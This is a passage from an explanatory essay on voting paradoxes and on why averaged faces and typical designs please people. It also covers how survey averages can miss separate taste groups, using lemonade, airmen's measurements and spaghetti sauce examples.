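*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes a version of the problem that can be found by counting ballots, without knowing anyone's full ranking. The paradox occurs when the combination of winning answers is the one the fewest people voted for. An earlier draft gives an extreme case with eleven voters and four offices. Democrats win each office 6–5, but nobody votes for all four Democrats, and the most common ballot has four Republicans.

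The draft also analyses the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who voted on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No voter chose the winning side on all 28. There are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, and most of them were bound to get no votes, so this result is less troubling than it sounds. Only 1.72% of voters cast the most common ballot apart from a blank one, which was a no on every proposition.

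A county's vote on three environmental bond issues on the same ballot is better evidence, since three questions allow only eight combinations. Voters approved two of the bonds and rejected the other, a result Brams and colleagues call an unpopular compromise. Fewer than 6% of them had voted for that combination, making it the fifth most common of the eight. About 26% had voted for all three bonds and 25% against all three. These two groups almost cancelled each other out, so the people who split their votes largely decided the result.

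The ballots do not show how much anyone disliked that compromise. A voter who wanted all three bonds got two of them and may have been fairly happy. Discussing one of their invented elections, Brams and colleagues warn that most voters do not necessarily prefer a more popular combination to the winning one. Only voters' rankings of all eight combinations could show whether most of them did in the bond election.

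With two yes-or-no questions and no abstentions, the combination of winning answers can never get the fewest votes, though it can come third out of four. In 1993 the US House of Representatives approved both President Clinton's budget and the NAFTA trade agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both. Most Democrats backed the budget, most Republicans backed NAFTA, and no Republican voted for the budget. The pollsters who asked about paintings and novels offered more than two answers, so their winning combination could get the fewest votes. Blue won with 44% and autumn with 33%, so possibly nobody chose both.

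A majority of voters can even disagree with most of the winning answers, which is known as Anscombe's paradox. Suppose two people answer yes to three questions, and three others each answer yes to a different one and no to the rest. Yes wins every question 3–2, but three of the five people answered no to two of the three questions. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) explains that if people count all the questions equally, a majority would vote for the exact opposite of the result. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox cannot occur if the winning sides average at least three-quarters of the vote.

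### Majorities that contradict each other

In all these cases the winning combination could at least be made, but majorities can also choose features that are impossible to combine. Suppose one resident wants the carnival on an uncluttered poster, another wants the bridge on an uncluttered poster, and a third wants both and does not mind clutter. Each request is easy to meet on its own. But two of the three residents want the carnival, two want the bridge, and two want no clutter. If two large subjects always look cluttered, no poster can satisfy all three majorities.

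List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Each claim therefore has majority support, but all three employees reject the sacrifice, a conflict philosophers call the discursive dilemma. The group buys the guard if it votes on the reasons but not if it votes on the conclusion.

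Procedures other than majority voting have this problem too. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts any set of consistent individual judgments, gives every person equal weight, and decides every claim by the same rule, using only the votes on that claim. The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining rankings.

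*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) shows that majority voting always respects a requirement that breaks down into rules linking no more than two yes-or-no questions each. For example, if every resident agrees that a night scene must not be pale yellow, there cannot be majorities for both a night scene and pale yellow, because the two majorities would share at least one resident, who would have to want both. Majority voting can break the rule about clutter because that rule links three questions, and three majorities need not have a member in common.

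List and Pettit also describe ways to avoid this problem. Sometimes people can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. If the number of people is odd, the majority answers then match those of the person in the middle, so at least one person wants the whole result. A group can also decide that some questions come first and let the answers settle the others, or give somebody the authority to resolve contradictions. Makers of polled works usually take that authority without asking, as Komar and Melamid did when they made their painting less simple than Americans had asked for so they could fit in the people and animals.

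### How many people asked for the whole novel?

None of the three polling projects published complete questionnaires from individual people, so nobody outside them can count how many chose every winning feature. It is still possible to make an estimate from the published shares. Comitta's recipe for the Wanted novel begins with seven general features: thriller or mystery (20%), 200–300 pages (36%), third person (56%), past tense (67%), straightforward storytelling (54%), realistic style (74%) and traditional form (62%). If people's answers to these questions were independent, so that liking thrillers told you nothing about liking the past tense, the share who chose all seven would be

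0.20 × 0.36 × 0.56 × 0.67 × 0.54 × 0.74 × 0.62 ≈ 0.0067

That is about 0.7%, or seven of the 1,045 respondents. On the same assumption, the full distribution would look like this.

| Winning features a person chose | Expected number of people |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 136 |
| 3 | 280 |
| 4 | 321 |
| 5 | 201 |
| 6 | 62 |
| 7 | 7 |

These preferences are almost certainly not independent. Someone who wants a traditional form probably also tends to want realism and a straightforward story, and such links would put more people at the top and bottom of the table. Based on the published shares alone, anywhere from zero to 209 respondents could have chosen all seven winning features. The maximum is 209 because only 20% chose thrillers or mysteries, so at least four in five respondents asked for something different in at least one respect, however the preferences are correlated.

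Correlation doesn't affect the average number of matches, which is the sum of the seven shares, or about 3.7. The average respondent therefore got about half of what they asked for. The winning shares average 53%, far below the three-quarters that rules out Anscombe's paradox for yes-or-no questions. The paradox doesn't occur in the table, though, because 57% of people match at least four of the seven features.

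The book could appeal to more than seven people. Someone who picked science fiction may enjoy a good thriller, and few readers would put a novel down because it ran to 320 pages. Each feature added to the recipe also shrinks the number of people who chose all of them. Adding "mysterious", which 35% chose as a mood, brings it down to about two. By the same arithmetic, almost no one asked for the exact features of any famous novel, yet many people like famous novels. The recipe has a serious problem only if missing some features they wanted spoils the ones people get, and percentages like these don't measure that.

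Soldier's estimate that fewer than 200 people would enjoy the most unwanted song rests on the same kind of multiplication. Komar and colleagues do not print the calculation, but a simple example gives a similar number. If a song had ten unpopular features, one listener in six enjoyed each feature, and these tastes were independent, about one person in 60 million would enjoy all ten, or roughly 100 people in the world of 1997. However, people who enjoy an operatic soprano rapping are probably more likely than most to put up with bagpipes. If even one person in a thousand had such adventurous taste, that would be nearly six million people.

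Soldier's figure also seems to assume that one hated feature is enough to ruin the song. He did not apply an equally strict standard to his 72% prediction for the most wanted song. If that song could please only listeners who had chosen every one of its features, its audience would also be very small.

### Asking about combinations

The simplest remedy is to ask people about whole combinations. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve as many combinations as they like or rank them all with a Borda count, at least when only two or three questions are related. Ana, Ben and Cleo could easily rank the eight possible posters. The poster with the carnival and the market would win with 19 points, and the crowded poster would get none.

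The number of possible combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so seventeen features give 131,072, too many for anyone to rank. If people name only their favourite combination, Xia and colleagues point out, a small group may scatter its votes so widely that no combination gets more than one. The organizers can shorten the list, but then they decide which works have a chance of winning.

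The committee can also vote on the features one at a time, announcing each result before the next vote. If it starts with the carnival, the carnival wins 2–1. Cleo then votes against the bridge, because with the carnival settled she would rather have the market beside it. The bridge loses 2–1, and everyone votes for the market. The resulting poster beats every other one head to head. But if the committee starts with the bridge, it ends up with the carnival and the bridge, which two of the three members like less. Whoever sets the order can therefore influence the result.

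When people vote in sequence, vote honestly and know all the other results before the last vote, the final combination cannot be everyone's last choice or lose to every alternative. This guarantee is fairly weak. In a three-issue example by Xia and colleagues, the result still loses to all but one of the alternatives, and everyone would prefer half of the possible outcomes to it. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) find that when people vote strategically, no voting order can completely prevent such paradoxes.

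The method works much better if the features have a natural order, so that what people want for each one depends only on those already decided. A poster might come close to this if residents choose the subject first, then the style, then the colours. This requires a separate round of voting for each decision. With a conditional ballot, residents can vote in a single round by answering questions such as "If the poster shows the carnival, should it also show the bridge?" But the number of questions grows quickly, from seven for three yes-or-no features to 1,023 for ten.

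Market researchers often use conjoint analysis, which needs far fewer answers from each person. They show people several complete products with different features, ask which they would choose, and estimate how much each feature adds to or takes away from a product's appeal. Because people must give up some features to get others, researchers can also tell from the choices how strongly people feel. In the case where each member gains two points and loses three, each subject lowers the average score by a third of a point, so the researchers would advise leaving out every subject, even though each had won its vote.

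The basic version adds up the values of the features, which assumes that they do not affect one another. Researchers can relax that assumption by adding interaction terms, which are extra values for features that appear together. With a term for night and pale yellow, for example, they might find that people like each alone but not the two together. Seven yes-or-no features make 21 possible pairs and 35 possible groups of three. Estimating the extra terms takes more respondents, or more choices from each, and researchers have to show people enough of the relevant combinations.

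Adding a value for each pair of features to the model is not always enough. In the original committee, where everyone dislikes clutter, suppose each subject is worth *a* points and each pair of subjects on the same poster adds *b*, which may be negative. If two subjects are better than one, *a* + *b* must be above zero. A poster with all three is then worth 3*a* + 3*b*, so the model would rate it above the bare poster, although all three members rank it last. Giving each subject and each pair its own value does not solve the problem. The model needs a term for all three together, and researchers will include one only if they suspect that it matters.

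Researchers also have to think of the features they test. A conjoint study could have tested whether Americans wanted George Washington in the same landscape as modern holidaymakers. But it would not have revealed that the figures in *America's Most Wanted* ignore one another unless someone had painted them and shown people the picture.

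## Averaging examples: why the typical pleases and where that stops

A maker can also average finished examples without asking anyone what they like. This avoids one problem with *America's Most Wanted*, because the parts come from examples that are already coherent. With faces, the results are often surprisingly good.

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton discovered the appeal of averaged faces in the 1870s while trying to picture the typical face of various groups, including criminals. He projected photographs of many people onto a single piece of film, lining them up by the eyes. According to FaceLab's *The ‘Averageness Hypothesis’ of attractiveness*, his colleagues unanimously found the blurry composites more attractive than the original faces. Galton agreed in *Composite Portraits*. Some of his sitters had committed crimes such as manslaughter or violent robbery, but he wrote that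 their "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared in the composites, which showed "not the criminal, but the man who is liable to fall into crime". The composites had therefore failed as pictures of the criminal type.

Langlois and Roggman (1990), in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, did the same thing by computer, averaging digitized photographs of faces. In three samples of men and three of women, adults judged the composites more attractive than almost all the individual faces in them. Averaging also makes a face more symmetrical, which could have explained the preference. Rhodes, Sumich and Byatt (1999), in *Are Average Facial Configurations Attractive Only Because of Their Symmetry?*, tested this by making all the images perfectly symmetrical, and averageness still affected how attractive they looked.

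Modern programs warp each face into the average shape of the group before blending, which keeps the result sharp. This works because all faces have the same parts in roughly the same places. A poster of the carnival and a poster of the bridge have no matching points, so laying one over the other would produce a smear. A designer could still aim for the most typical station poster by using the features such posters usually share. Psychologists call the most typical or average member of a category its prototype, and people tend to like prototypes of many kinds of thing.

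One explanation for the appeal of average faces is that they signal health in a possible mate. But Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006), in *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, point out that average faces have only a weak relation to actual health. In earlier studies, Halberstadt and Rhodes had also found the same preference for dogs, birds, fish, cars and even watches. Figl, Miniukovich and colleagues (2025), in *The danger of not being typical*, review similar findings for brands, packaging and shops. In one study they describe, crowdworkers judged more than 3,000 websites, and typicality had a stronger link to trustworthiness than usability or good looks did. That study was correlational, so established companies may simply have both conventional websites and good reputations. (People who rate AI-written text seem to lean towards the familiar as well,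 a tendency known as typicality bias.)

### Why the typical is easy to like

Winkielman and colleagues attribute the preference to processing fluency, the ease with which the mind perceives and classifies something. On their account, people who see many members of a category get a sense of its centre, and then need less effort to classify a new member near it. Low effort feels mildly pleasant, perhaps because it suggests that they have recognized the thing correctly and that it is familiar, so probably harmless. People take this feeling as a reaction to the thing itself. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) had already built a general theory of aesthetic pleasure on the same idea.

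In earlier experiments, people liked a picture more when researchers made it easier to see, by raising the contrast or showing it for longer. They also rated it as less ugly, so they were not just giving higher ratings to clearer pictures.

To test the rest of the account, Winkielman and colleagues needed objects that meant nothing to anyone. They placed eight dots at random on a grid to make a prototype, then moved the dots to make distorted versions. At the mildest of four levels of distortion, each dot had a 75% chance of staying put. At the strongest, every dot moved, on average by about two and a half times its own width. In the first experiment, 68 students learned to tell apart two categories of these patterns, called Acks and Blubs, from 80 distorted examples, without seeing either prototype. They rated the attractiveness of 120 new patterns, then classified the same patterns as fast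 as they could. In the second experiment, 66 students did much the same with distorted squares and diamonds.

| Correlation across the 120 patterns | Random dots | Squares and diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and time to classify | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Distortion and attractiveness | −0.37 | −0.80 |
| Time to classify and attractiveness | −0.48 | −0.78 |
| Distortion and attractiveness, with time held constant | −0.20 | −0.62 |

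A correlation of 1 or −1 means two things change in perfect step, and 0 means they have no such relation. The more distorted a pattern was, the longer students took to classify it and the less attractive they found it. If ease of classification explained the whole preference, the last row would be zero. Ease accounts for about half of the preference with random dots, and a little over a third with squares and diamonds, according to a simple calculation from these correlations. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that people may also dislike a distorted square because it is a poor square, without four equal sides. Each pattern's score is an average over the students, so the table does not show how similar the students' tastes were.

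Correlations like these cannot establish that ease causes liking, so in a third experiment Winkielman and colleagues controlled which patterns were easy. They showed 21 students fifteen distortions of a hidden prototype for a second each, then showed them that prototype and one from a category they had not seen. The students liked the prototype of the familiar category more, a preference that Winkielman and colleagues call "genuine, if mild". Electrodes on the students' cheeks also recorded more activity in the muscle used for smiling when they saw it, starting within the first second. A distorted pattern that they had already seen once got no reliable advantage.

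The pattern the students favoured therefore depended on what they had seen seconds earlier. This bears on Melamid's question in Bayonne, whether people liked the landscapes in the shop or had nothing else to buy. If most of the pictures someone has seen are landscapes, landscapes should be easier for them to take in, and so more pleasant. Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024), in *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, report that after enough exposure to unusual patterns, people find them easier to take in and like them more.

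### Typical of something people dislike

Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman (2020), in *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences*, asked what happens when people have bad associations with a category. They used similar dot patterns, but paired those in one category with pleasant photographs, such as a puppy, and those in the other with unpleasant ones, such as dental treatment. Students then rated the hidden prototypes and some less typical examples from 1 to 9. In the first experiment, the researchers analysed ratings from 96 students who had learned the category names, and in the second, from 80 who had not.

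| Category | Prototype | New, less typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, first experiment | 6.30 | 6.00 |
| Unpleasant, first experiment | 4.01 | 4.20 |
| Pleasant, second experiment | 6.22 | 5.81 |
| Unpleasant, second experiment | 3.35 | 3.68 |

Students liked the prototype more than the other examples when the category was pleasant, and less when it was unpleasant. Overall, typicality made no significant difference to liking. The photographs changed ratings by about two points or more, while typicality changed them by less than half a point.

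In a third experiment with 57 people, Vogel and colleagues also measured how fast people classified the patterns. People were about 32 milliseconds faster with each of four steps towards the prototype, whether the category was pleasant or unpleasant. But faster classification went with higher ratings in the pleasant category and lower ratings in the unpleasant one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ease always feels good.

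A 2024 follow-up, *The role of category valence in prototype preference*, added a neutral category. The reversal for unpleasant categories appeared again, but people preferred the prototype about as strongly in the neutral category as in the pleasant one. People therefore seem to like typical examples partly because they are easy to process, but feelings about the category also affect how much they like them. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people may not have applied their feelings about criminals to Galton's composite criminal because it no longer looked like one.

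A designer who aims for the typical relies on people already liking that kind of thing. If residents are sick of posters of bridges, the most typical bridge poster could be the one they like least.

### Better than average

Langlois and Roggman's composites beat almost every face that went into them, but not quite all. Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, tested whether they could improve on the average. FaceLab describes how they did it. They took photographs of 60 young women and had people rate each face from 1 to 7. They made one composite from all 60 faces and another from the fifteen with the highest ratings. They then made a third face by exaggerating the difference in shape between the two composites:

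exaggerated shape = attractive average + *k* × (attractive average − overall average)

Here *k* is a positive number that sets the degree of exaggeration. People preferred the average of the 15 attractive faces to the average of all 60, and preferred the exaggerated face to both, although it was the least average of the three. Japanese and white observers had preferences in the same direction.

In *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness* (1996), Rhodes and Tremewan used a caricature program to vary how average faces were, and found that the more average ones were more attractive and that caricatures were not. This need not contradict Perrett and colleagues' result, because a caricature exaggerates whatever is unusual about one person, such as a long nose, while Perrett and colleagues exaggerated only what the best-liked faces had in common. In *Dissociating averageness and attractiveness*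 (2007), DeBruine, Jones and colleagues also found, across five experiments, that some features are particularly attractive without being average.

Averageness may not matter much to how attractive a face is. *A Statistical Model of Facial Attractiveness* reports that averageness and how masculine or feminine a face looks explain relatively little of the variation in attractiveness, especially among men.

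An average is a safe choice because it beats most of the examples, but it loses some of what made the best ones good. Perrett and colleagues could improve on the average only because they had asked people for ratings, since they could not have learned from the photographs alone which direction to change it.

### Halfway between two categories

Averaging can also go wrong when the examples belong to different categories. *Johnny Depp, Reconsidered* (Owen, Halberstadt and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2014 study in which Halberstadt and Winkielman tested this with faces from two invented families. People took longer to classify blends of the two families and found them less attractive than typical members of either. This happened only when they had to think about which family a face belonged to, not when they simply rated the faces.

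Owen and colleagues tried the same thing with gender. They blended ten pairs of male and female faces in ten equal steps, and 81 students rated the resulting 110 faces. Half of the students first had to classify each face as male or female, while the others pressed the space bar when it appeared. Both groups generally liked the more female faces better. But in the group that classified the faces, ratings dipped for those near the middle, which also took the longest to classify.

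Owen and colleagues ran a second study, with 112 students, to test whether the dip arose just because students who classified the faces had looked at them harder. One group classified faces by race instead of gender, which took about as long but produced no dip.

The dip was statistically clear within the groups that classified by gender. Tests of whether it differed between tasks fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.06 and 0.075), so the evidence for a difference is only suggestive. But being halfway between male and female did not help the blends in any group, even when nobody had to classify them.

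The station poster that is half neon and half Victorian engraving could have the same problem. A resident who wonders which style it is meant to be may find it irritating, while someone who glances at it on the way to a train might not mind it. Applying the result to posters is a guess, since these experiments used only faces.

### When the average adds nothing

People can know a category well and still not prefer its average. Diel and Lewis (2022), in *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, used greebles, which are computer-generated, vaguely animal-like objects that psychologists invented for experiments on learning. One group of students spent about an hour a day for five days learning to name individual greebles and their families. Another group had never seen a greeble. Both groups then rated 25 ordinary greebles, ten with misplaced body parts, and six averaged ones.

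Diel and Lewis expected training to make the averaged greebles more attractive, but it did not. They relied mainly on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For both trained and untrained students, the hypothesis that averaged and ordinary greebles were equally attractive predicted the data two and a half to three times as well as the hypothesis that they differed. Ordinary significance tests showed a slight advantage for the averages, but even people who had never seen a greeble showed it, and it did not grow with exposure. Diel and Lewis think the blending itself was probably responsible, for instance by smoothing the greebles' surfaces.

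Training had a much larger effect on how students saw the distorted greebles. After a week of training, students found them far more uncanny than ordinary ones, while untrained students saw little difference. The training did not make students fond of average greebles.

Blending tends to smooth skin, so there is reason for some caution about composite faces too. This is less of a problem for Perrett and colleagues, who compared composites with one another.

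Ordinary products don't always show the effect either. Cho, Yoon and Park (2024), in *Neural processing of prototypicality and simplicity of product design*, showed 19 people in a brain scanner 112 outline drawings of chairs and computer speakers. The drawings that were both unusual and complicated took about a tenth of a second longer to rate, but neither typicality nor simplicity significantly affected how much people liked the designs. With so few people and a four-point scale, the study could easily have missed a small preference.

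### Novelty and individuality

The designer Raymond Loewy's rule was to make things "most advanced yet acceptable", meaning as new as possible while still recognizably typical. Mutter and Hübner (2024), in *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, cite evidence that this works for product design. They also cite a study in which novelty mattered more to people who were more interested in the kind of product, so someone with little interest in kettles may prefer one that looks typical.

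Mutter and Hübner describe a model that combines novelty and fluency. In it, a viewer's first, automatic reaction depends on how easy the work is to take in. A viewer who is interested, or bothered by that reaction, then looks more closely. If the work turns out to be easier to make sense of than expected, the viewer enjoys it, and this second judgement can replace the first. Yoo and colleagues similarly revise the fluency theory to allow for people's expectations and goals. For example, a snow shovel is harder to make sense of in a museum than in a garage, and some viewers go to museums hoping for a puzzle.

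In Mutter and Hübner's experiments, students, including some from a design course, arranged simple shapes into pictures for other people to judge. Expertise made little difference when the task was to make the most beautiful picture, and experts and non-experts largely agreed on which pictures were beautiful. But experts were better at both making and judging creative pictures. This suggests that polling the general public is more useful for making a pleasing arrangement than an original one.

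The psychologist Bruno Repp measured quality and individuality separately in a 1997 study of piano playing. Performances of the same piece are easy to average because their notes line up, as the eyes and noses of different faces do. Repp averaged several pianists' performances and had people judge the result alongside the originals. In two experiments, which he called preliminary, they rated the average performance high in quality but low in individuality.

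This is close to the blandness of the Skyline poster. The average pianist might be ideal for a recording to accompany a ballet class. But someone who already owns five recordings of the piece has much less reason to buy this one, and a survey that asked only about quality would not reveal that.

### From fluency to kitsch

Averaging makes a work typical, and people find typical things pleasant because they are easy to recognize. Kitsch also pleases by being easy to recognize, but many easily recognized things are not kitsch, so this similarity doesn't show that averaging produces kitsch.

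Fluency matches one of Kulka's three conditions, that viewers recognize the subject instantly and effortlessly. It doesn't supply the stock emotions he also requires. A washing machine is about as easy to recognize as a kitten, but it doesn't stir the same feelings. The dot patterns that students preferred had no subject.

Kulka's remaining condition is that the picture adds little to what viewers already associate with its subject. High contrast and symmetry make a picture easier to take in, but a painter can use both in a picture that changes how people think about the old bridge. Typicality is more relevant to this condition than ease, because a picture that closely resembles other pictures of bridges probably adds little to what viewers associate with them. Even so, a typical picture of a washing machine lacks the emotion that Kulka also requires.

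Vogel and colleagues' work suggests a more specific route to kitsch. People seem to like a typical member of a pleasant category both because it is easy to recognize and because they like the category. A painter who paints the most typical kitten possible benefits from both effects. In Ortlieb and Carbon's formula, averaging should raise identifiability and conventionality, but the kitschiness score will stay low unless the emotional charge is also high.

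Whether averaging leads to kitsch therefore depends mostly on the examples. If every picture in the Bayonne shop is a sentimental sunset, the average will probably be one too. If the examples are mixed, the average could lose their emotion, since a blend of a crying child and a laughing one would express neither feeling clearly. The result would be closer to Skyline than to the kitten on the bridge.

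### Averaging works and averaging opinions

Research on prototypes is about averages of examples, such as the faces Galton averaged. Komar and Melamid instead combined people's opinions about paintings, and the research gives little reason to expect a work made that way to be typical of anything. The parts of *America's Most Wanted* are familiar, but the whole may be rather puzzling because very few landscapes show George Washington among holidaymakers by a lake.

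Averaging opinions doesn't favour average works. If everyone in town loves the same eccentric poster, it will get a high average mark. Perrett and colleagues averaged people's ratings to choose fifteen faces, then averaged the faces themselves.

Averaging can also remove what a particular person cared about. Galton made composite portraits of families and thought them more refined than any individual member, but he found that people disliked being blended with their own brothers and sisters, which he thought rather silly. Many Americans told pollsters that they would commission a portrait of themselves or their children, and they would probably have understood the objection.

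The more people's tastes overlap, the better an average opinion predicts one person's opinion. Suppose a person's rating of a picture is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a private part that is unrelated to anyone else's. When a pollster averages many people's ratings, the private parts cancel out and the shared part remains. If the shared part makes up 25% of the variation in each person's ratings, any two people's ratings will correlate at 0.25, and the average of a large crowd will correlate with each person's ratings at √0.25, or 0.5. The crowd is a better guide than a single neighbour but leaves 75% of the variation in that person's ratings unexplained.

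Edward Vessel and colleagues reported in 2018 that people's tastes are more alike for faces and natural landscapes than for buildings and works of art. The best-known successes of averaging therefore come from faces, where pooled ratings are an unusually good guide to individual taste. Averaging is harder for a landscape painting designed by poll, because people who like the same landscapes may still disagree about paintings of them.

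Agreement may also be low either because each resident has their own taste or because the town contains two camps whose members agree with each other. A poster's average mark could be the same in both cases.

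## Finding out whether tastes form one group or several

Suppose a company wants to sell one lemonade to a whole town and asks people how sweet they would like it, from 0 to 10. Half say 2 and half say 8. The average is 5, which nobody asked for. It could still be the best recipe or the worst, depending on how quickly people's enjoyment falls as the drink gets further from their ideal.

A common assumption is that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from a person's ideal, so a recipe six points off is four times as bad as one three points off. At 5, everyone is three points from their ideal, and average dissatisfaction is 9. At 2, half the town gets its ideal and the other half is six points off, so the average is 18. No recipe beats 5, because the average of a set of answers has the smallest total squared distance from them. A company that averages the answers is therefore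 acting as if dissatisfaction grew this way. If it grew only in proportion to distance, every recipe from 2 to 8 would do equally well.

But perhaps people buy a lemonade only if it is within two points of their ideal. Then a lemonade at 5 sells to nobody, while one at 2 or 8 sells to half the town. The compromise fails because people's tolerance is less than half the gap between the groups. If people would accept a lemonade three points from their ideal, the one at 5 would sell to everyone.

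Liking probably fades more gradually than that. Suppose it follows a bell curve:

liking = exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²)

Here *d* is the distance from a person's ideal and *s* is the spread, or standard deviation, of the curve. Liking is 1 at the ideal and falls towards 0 as *d* grows, more slowly when *s* is larger.

| | Sweetness 2 | Sweetness 5 | Sweetness 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dissatisfaction (squared distance) | 18 | 9 | 18 |
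| Share who buy (within two points) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Average liking, spread of 2 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Average liking, spread of 4 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

*Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) states that the sum of two equal bell curves has a single peak, at the midpoint, if and only if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. The lemonade ideals are six points apart, so 5 is the best recipe only if the standard deviation is at least 3.

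*Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) includes a short proof that the midpoint becomes a low point when the two groups' centres are more than two standard deviations apart. A bell curve gets steeper until one standard deviation from its centre, then flattens out. If the midpoint is on the steepening part of each group's curve, moving the recipe towards one group means the other loses more than the first gains. If it is on the flattening part, the first group gains more than the other loses, so the company does better by making the recipe for one group.

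With a spread of 2, the recipe with the highest average is about 2.1 (or 7.9). Half the town's liking for it is close to zero, whereas a recipe of 5 would give everyone 0.32. A company selling lemonade might accept leaving out half the town, but a council choosing the only poster in the station might not.

### More features, fewer average people

As the number of features grows, people who are average on all of them become hard to find, even when everyone belongs to a single group. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, showed this using measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He picked ten measurements that were useful for designing clothing, though he thought cockpit measurements would have given much the same result. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. This range was fairly generous, usually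 covering at least a quarter of the men and a full clothing size. He then went through the measurements one at a time, keeping only the men who were average on all of them so far.

The last column shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated, calculated from the number who were average on each one.

| Measurement added | Men remaining | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
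| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Tall men tend to have long arms, so more men remained than if the measurements had been unrelated. But each new measurement removed at least a third of those left. Daniels also checked 100 measurements of one of the last two men. Only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population, while 29 were below it and 9 above.

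A shortage of average people, like the one among the airmen, is not evidence of separate groups. In a single bell-shaped population, more people are near the average than near any other point, but each added measurement gives them another way to be unusual. For the same reason, probably few of Comitta's respondents had asked for every feature of the Wanted novel.

It also doesn't make the average a bad design if people can tolerate being a little off in several ways. Daniels advised designers to look at the whole range of sizes. A doorway just high enough for the average man, about 5 feet 9 inches tall, would make about half of men stoop, but one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% walk through upright. That works because short people don't mind a tall door. A lemonade recipe can't accommodate people in the same way, because adding sugar for some makes it worse for those who like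 it tart, although the company could serve the sugar separately.

### When the most popular choice is already taken

Even if most people really do want the middle option, a new product can do badly there because it may have to share those buyers with existing brands. Marketing researchers call overlooking this the majority fallacy, after an argument Alfred Kuehn and Ralph Day made in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1962. *Discovering the Majority Fallacy* (Smead and Finn, 1979) explains it with a soft drink. Most people in a taste test find one version too tart, another too sweet and a third about right, so the company launches the third. But if four established brands already taste like that, the new one can expect at most about 20% of the market.

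Suppose 60% of people want the medium drink and 20% want each of the other two. A fifth medium brand would get 12% of the market if all five split the medium buyers equally, while the only tart brand would get 20%. *Majority Fallacy Game with Independent Student Simulation and a Case* (McCain and Bowman, 1984) adds that companies have very likely already introduced products at any level in high demand.

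Smead and Finn turned the argument into a classroom game. Each team designed a product by choosing one of six levels for each of three attributes, which allowed 216 products. The teams could see on a map how many consumers preferred each one. The map had one large peak and two smaller ones. By the third move, almost all the students were writing that it was foolish to compete for the large groups, and a team that moved to the emptiest part of the map won a large share.

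The game shows that the reasoning works under its own rules, but not that markets behave this way. In McCain and Bowman's version, every consumer buys the nearest product, however far it is from what they want. Real customers might drink water instead, which would make the empty part of the map less profitable.

The majority fallacy also has little to do with falling between groups, because the medium drink pleases most people and its only problem is competition from similar drinks. Publishers face the same problem, though a station with room for only one poster doesn't. Comitta's poll answers matched much of what already sells, so a novel built from them has to compete with many similar thrillers.

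### The spaghetti sauce story

Prego, a spaghetti sauce brand owned by Campbell's, is the best-known case of a company finding a neglected group. The market researcher Howard Moskowitz had people taste 45 varieties of sauce for the company. Gladwell (2004), whose *New Yorker* article *The Ketchup Conundrum* made the work famous, writes that everyone had a slightly different idea of the perfect sauce, but that most people's preferences fell into three broad groups: plain, spicy and extra-chunky. Supermarkets sold no extra-chunky sauce at the time. According to Gladwell, the new category was worth "hundreds of millions of dollars" to Prego over the next decade.

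The best support for this comes from Monica Wood, then head of market research at Campbell's. She told Gladwell that the group had been "completely untapped", that the company launched the extra-chunky sauce in about 1989–90, and that it was extraordinarily successful. She was in a good position to know, but she was also describing a success of her own department. It is less clear how much Campbell's gained, because Gladwell's phrase could refer to sales or profit. Some buyers had presumably switched from Prego's other sauces, so the company may have gained less than the category brought in.

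People also often say that a third of Americans prefer extra-chunky sauce. The Columbian's *spaghetti emerges from the dark ages* attributes that figure to a TED talk by Gladwell and dates the discovery to the early 1980s, several years before the launch that Wood remembers. Gladwell's description of the three groups in the article doesn't give their sizes, which need not be equal. The story is decent evidence that Campbell's found people who weren't suited by any sauce on sale, but poor evidence of how many there were.

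### Looking for groups

The easiest precaution is to plot the answers before averaging them. In the lemonade example, the company would see one bar at 2, another at 8 and nothing in between, which is enough to show that tastes form two groups.

Real answers are more scattered, and groups can overlap so much that they form a single hump. The two-standard-deviation rule also applies to the number of people who want each level of sweetness. If the company is deciding only about sweetness, the overlap does little harm, because plenty of people want a level near the middle, whichever group they belong to.

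A small group is easier to overlook. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* notes that even well-separated groups produce only one peak if nearly everyone belongs to one of them. If the groups have the same spread and are three standard deviations apart, a minority of less than about 19% has no peak of its own, although it might be large enough to support a product.

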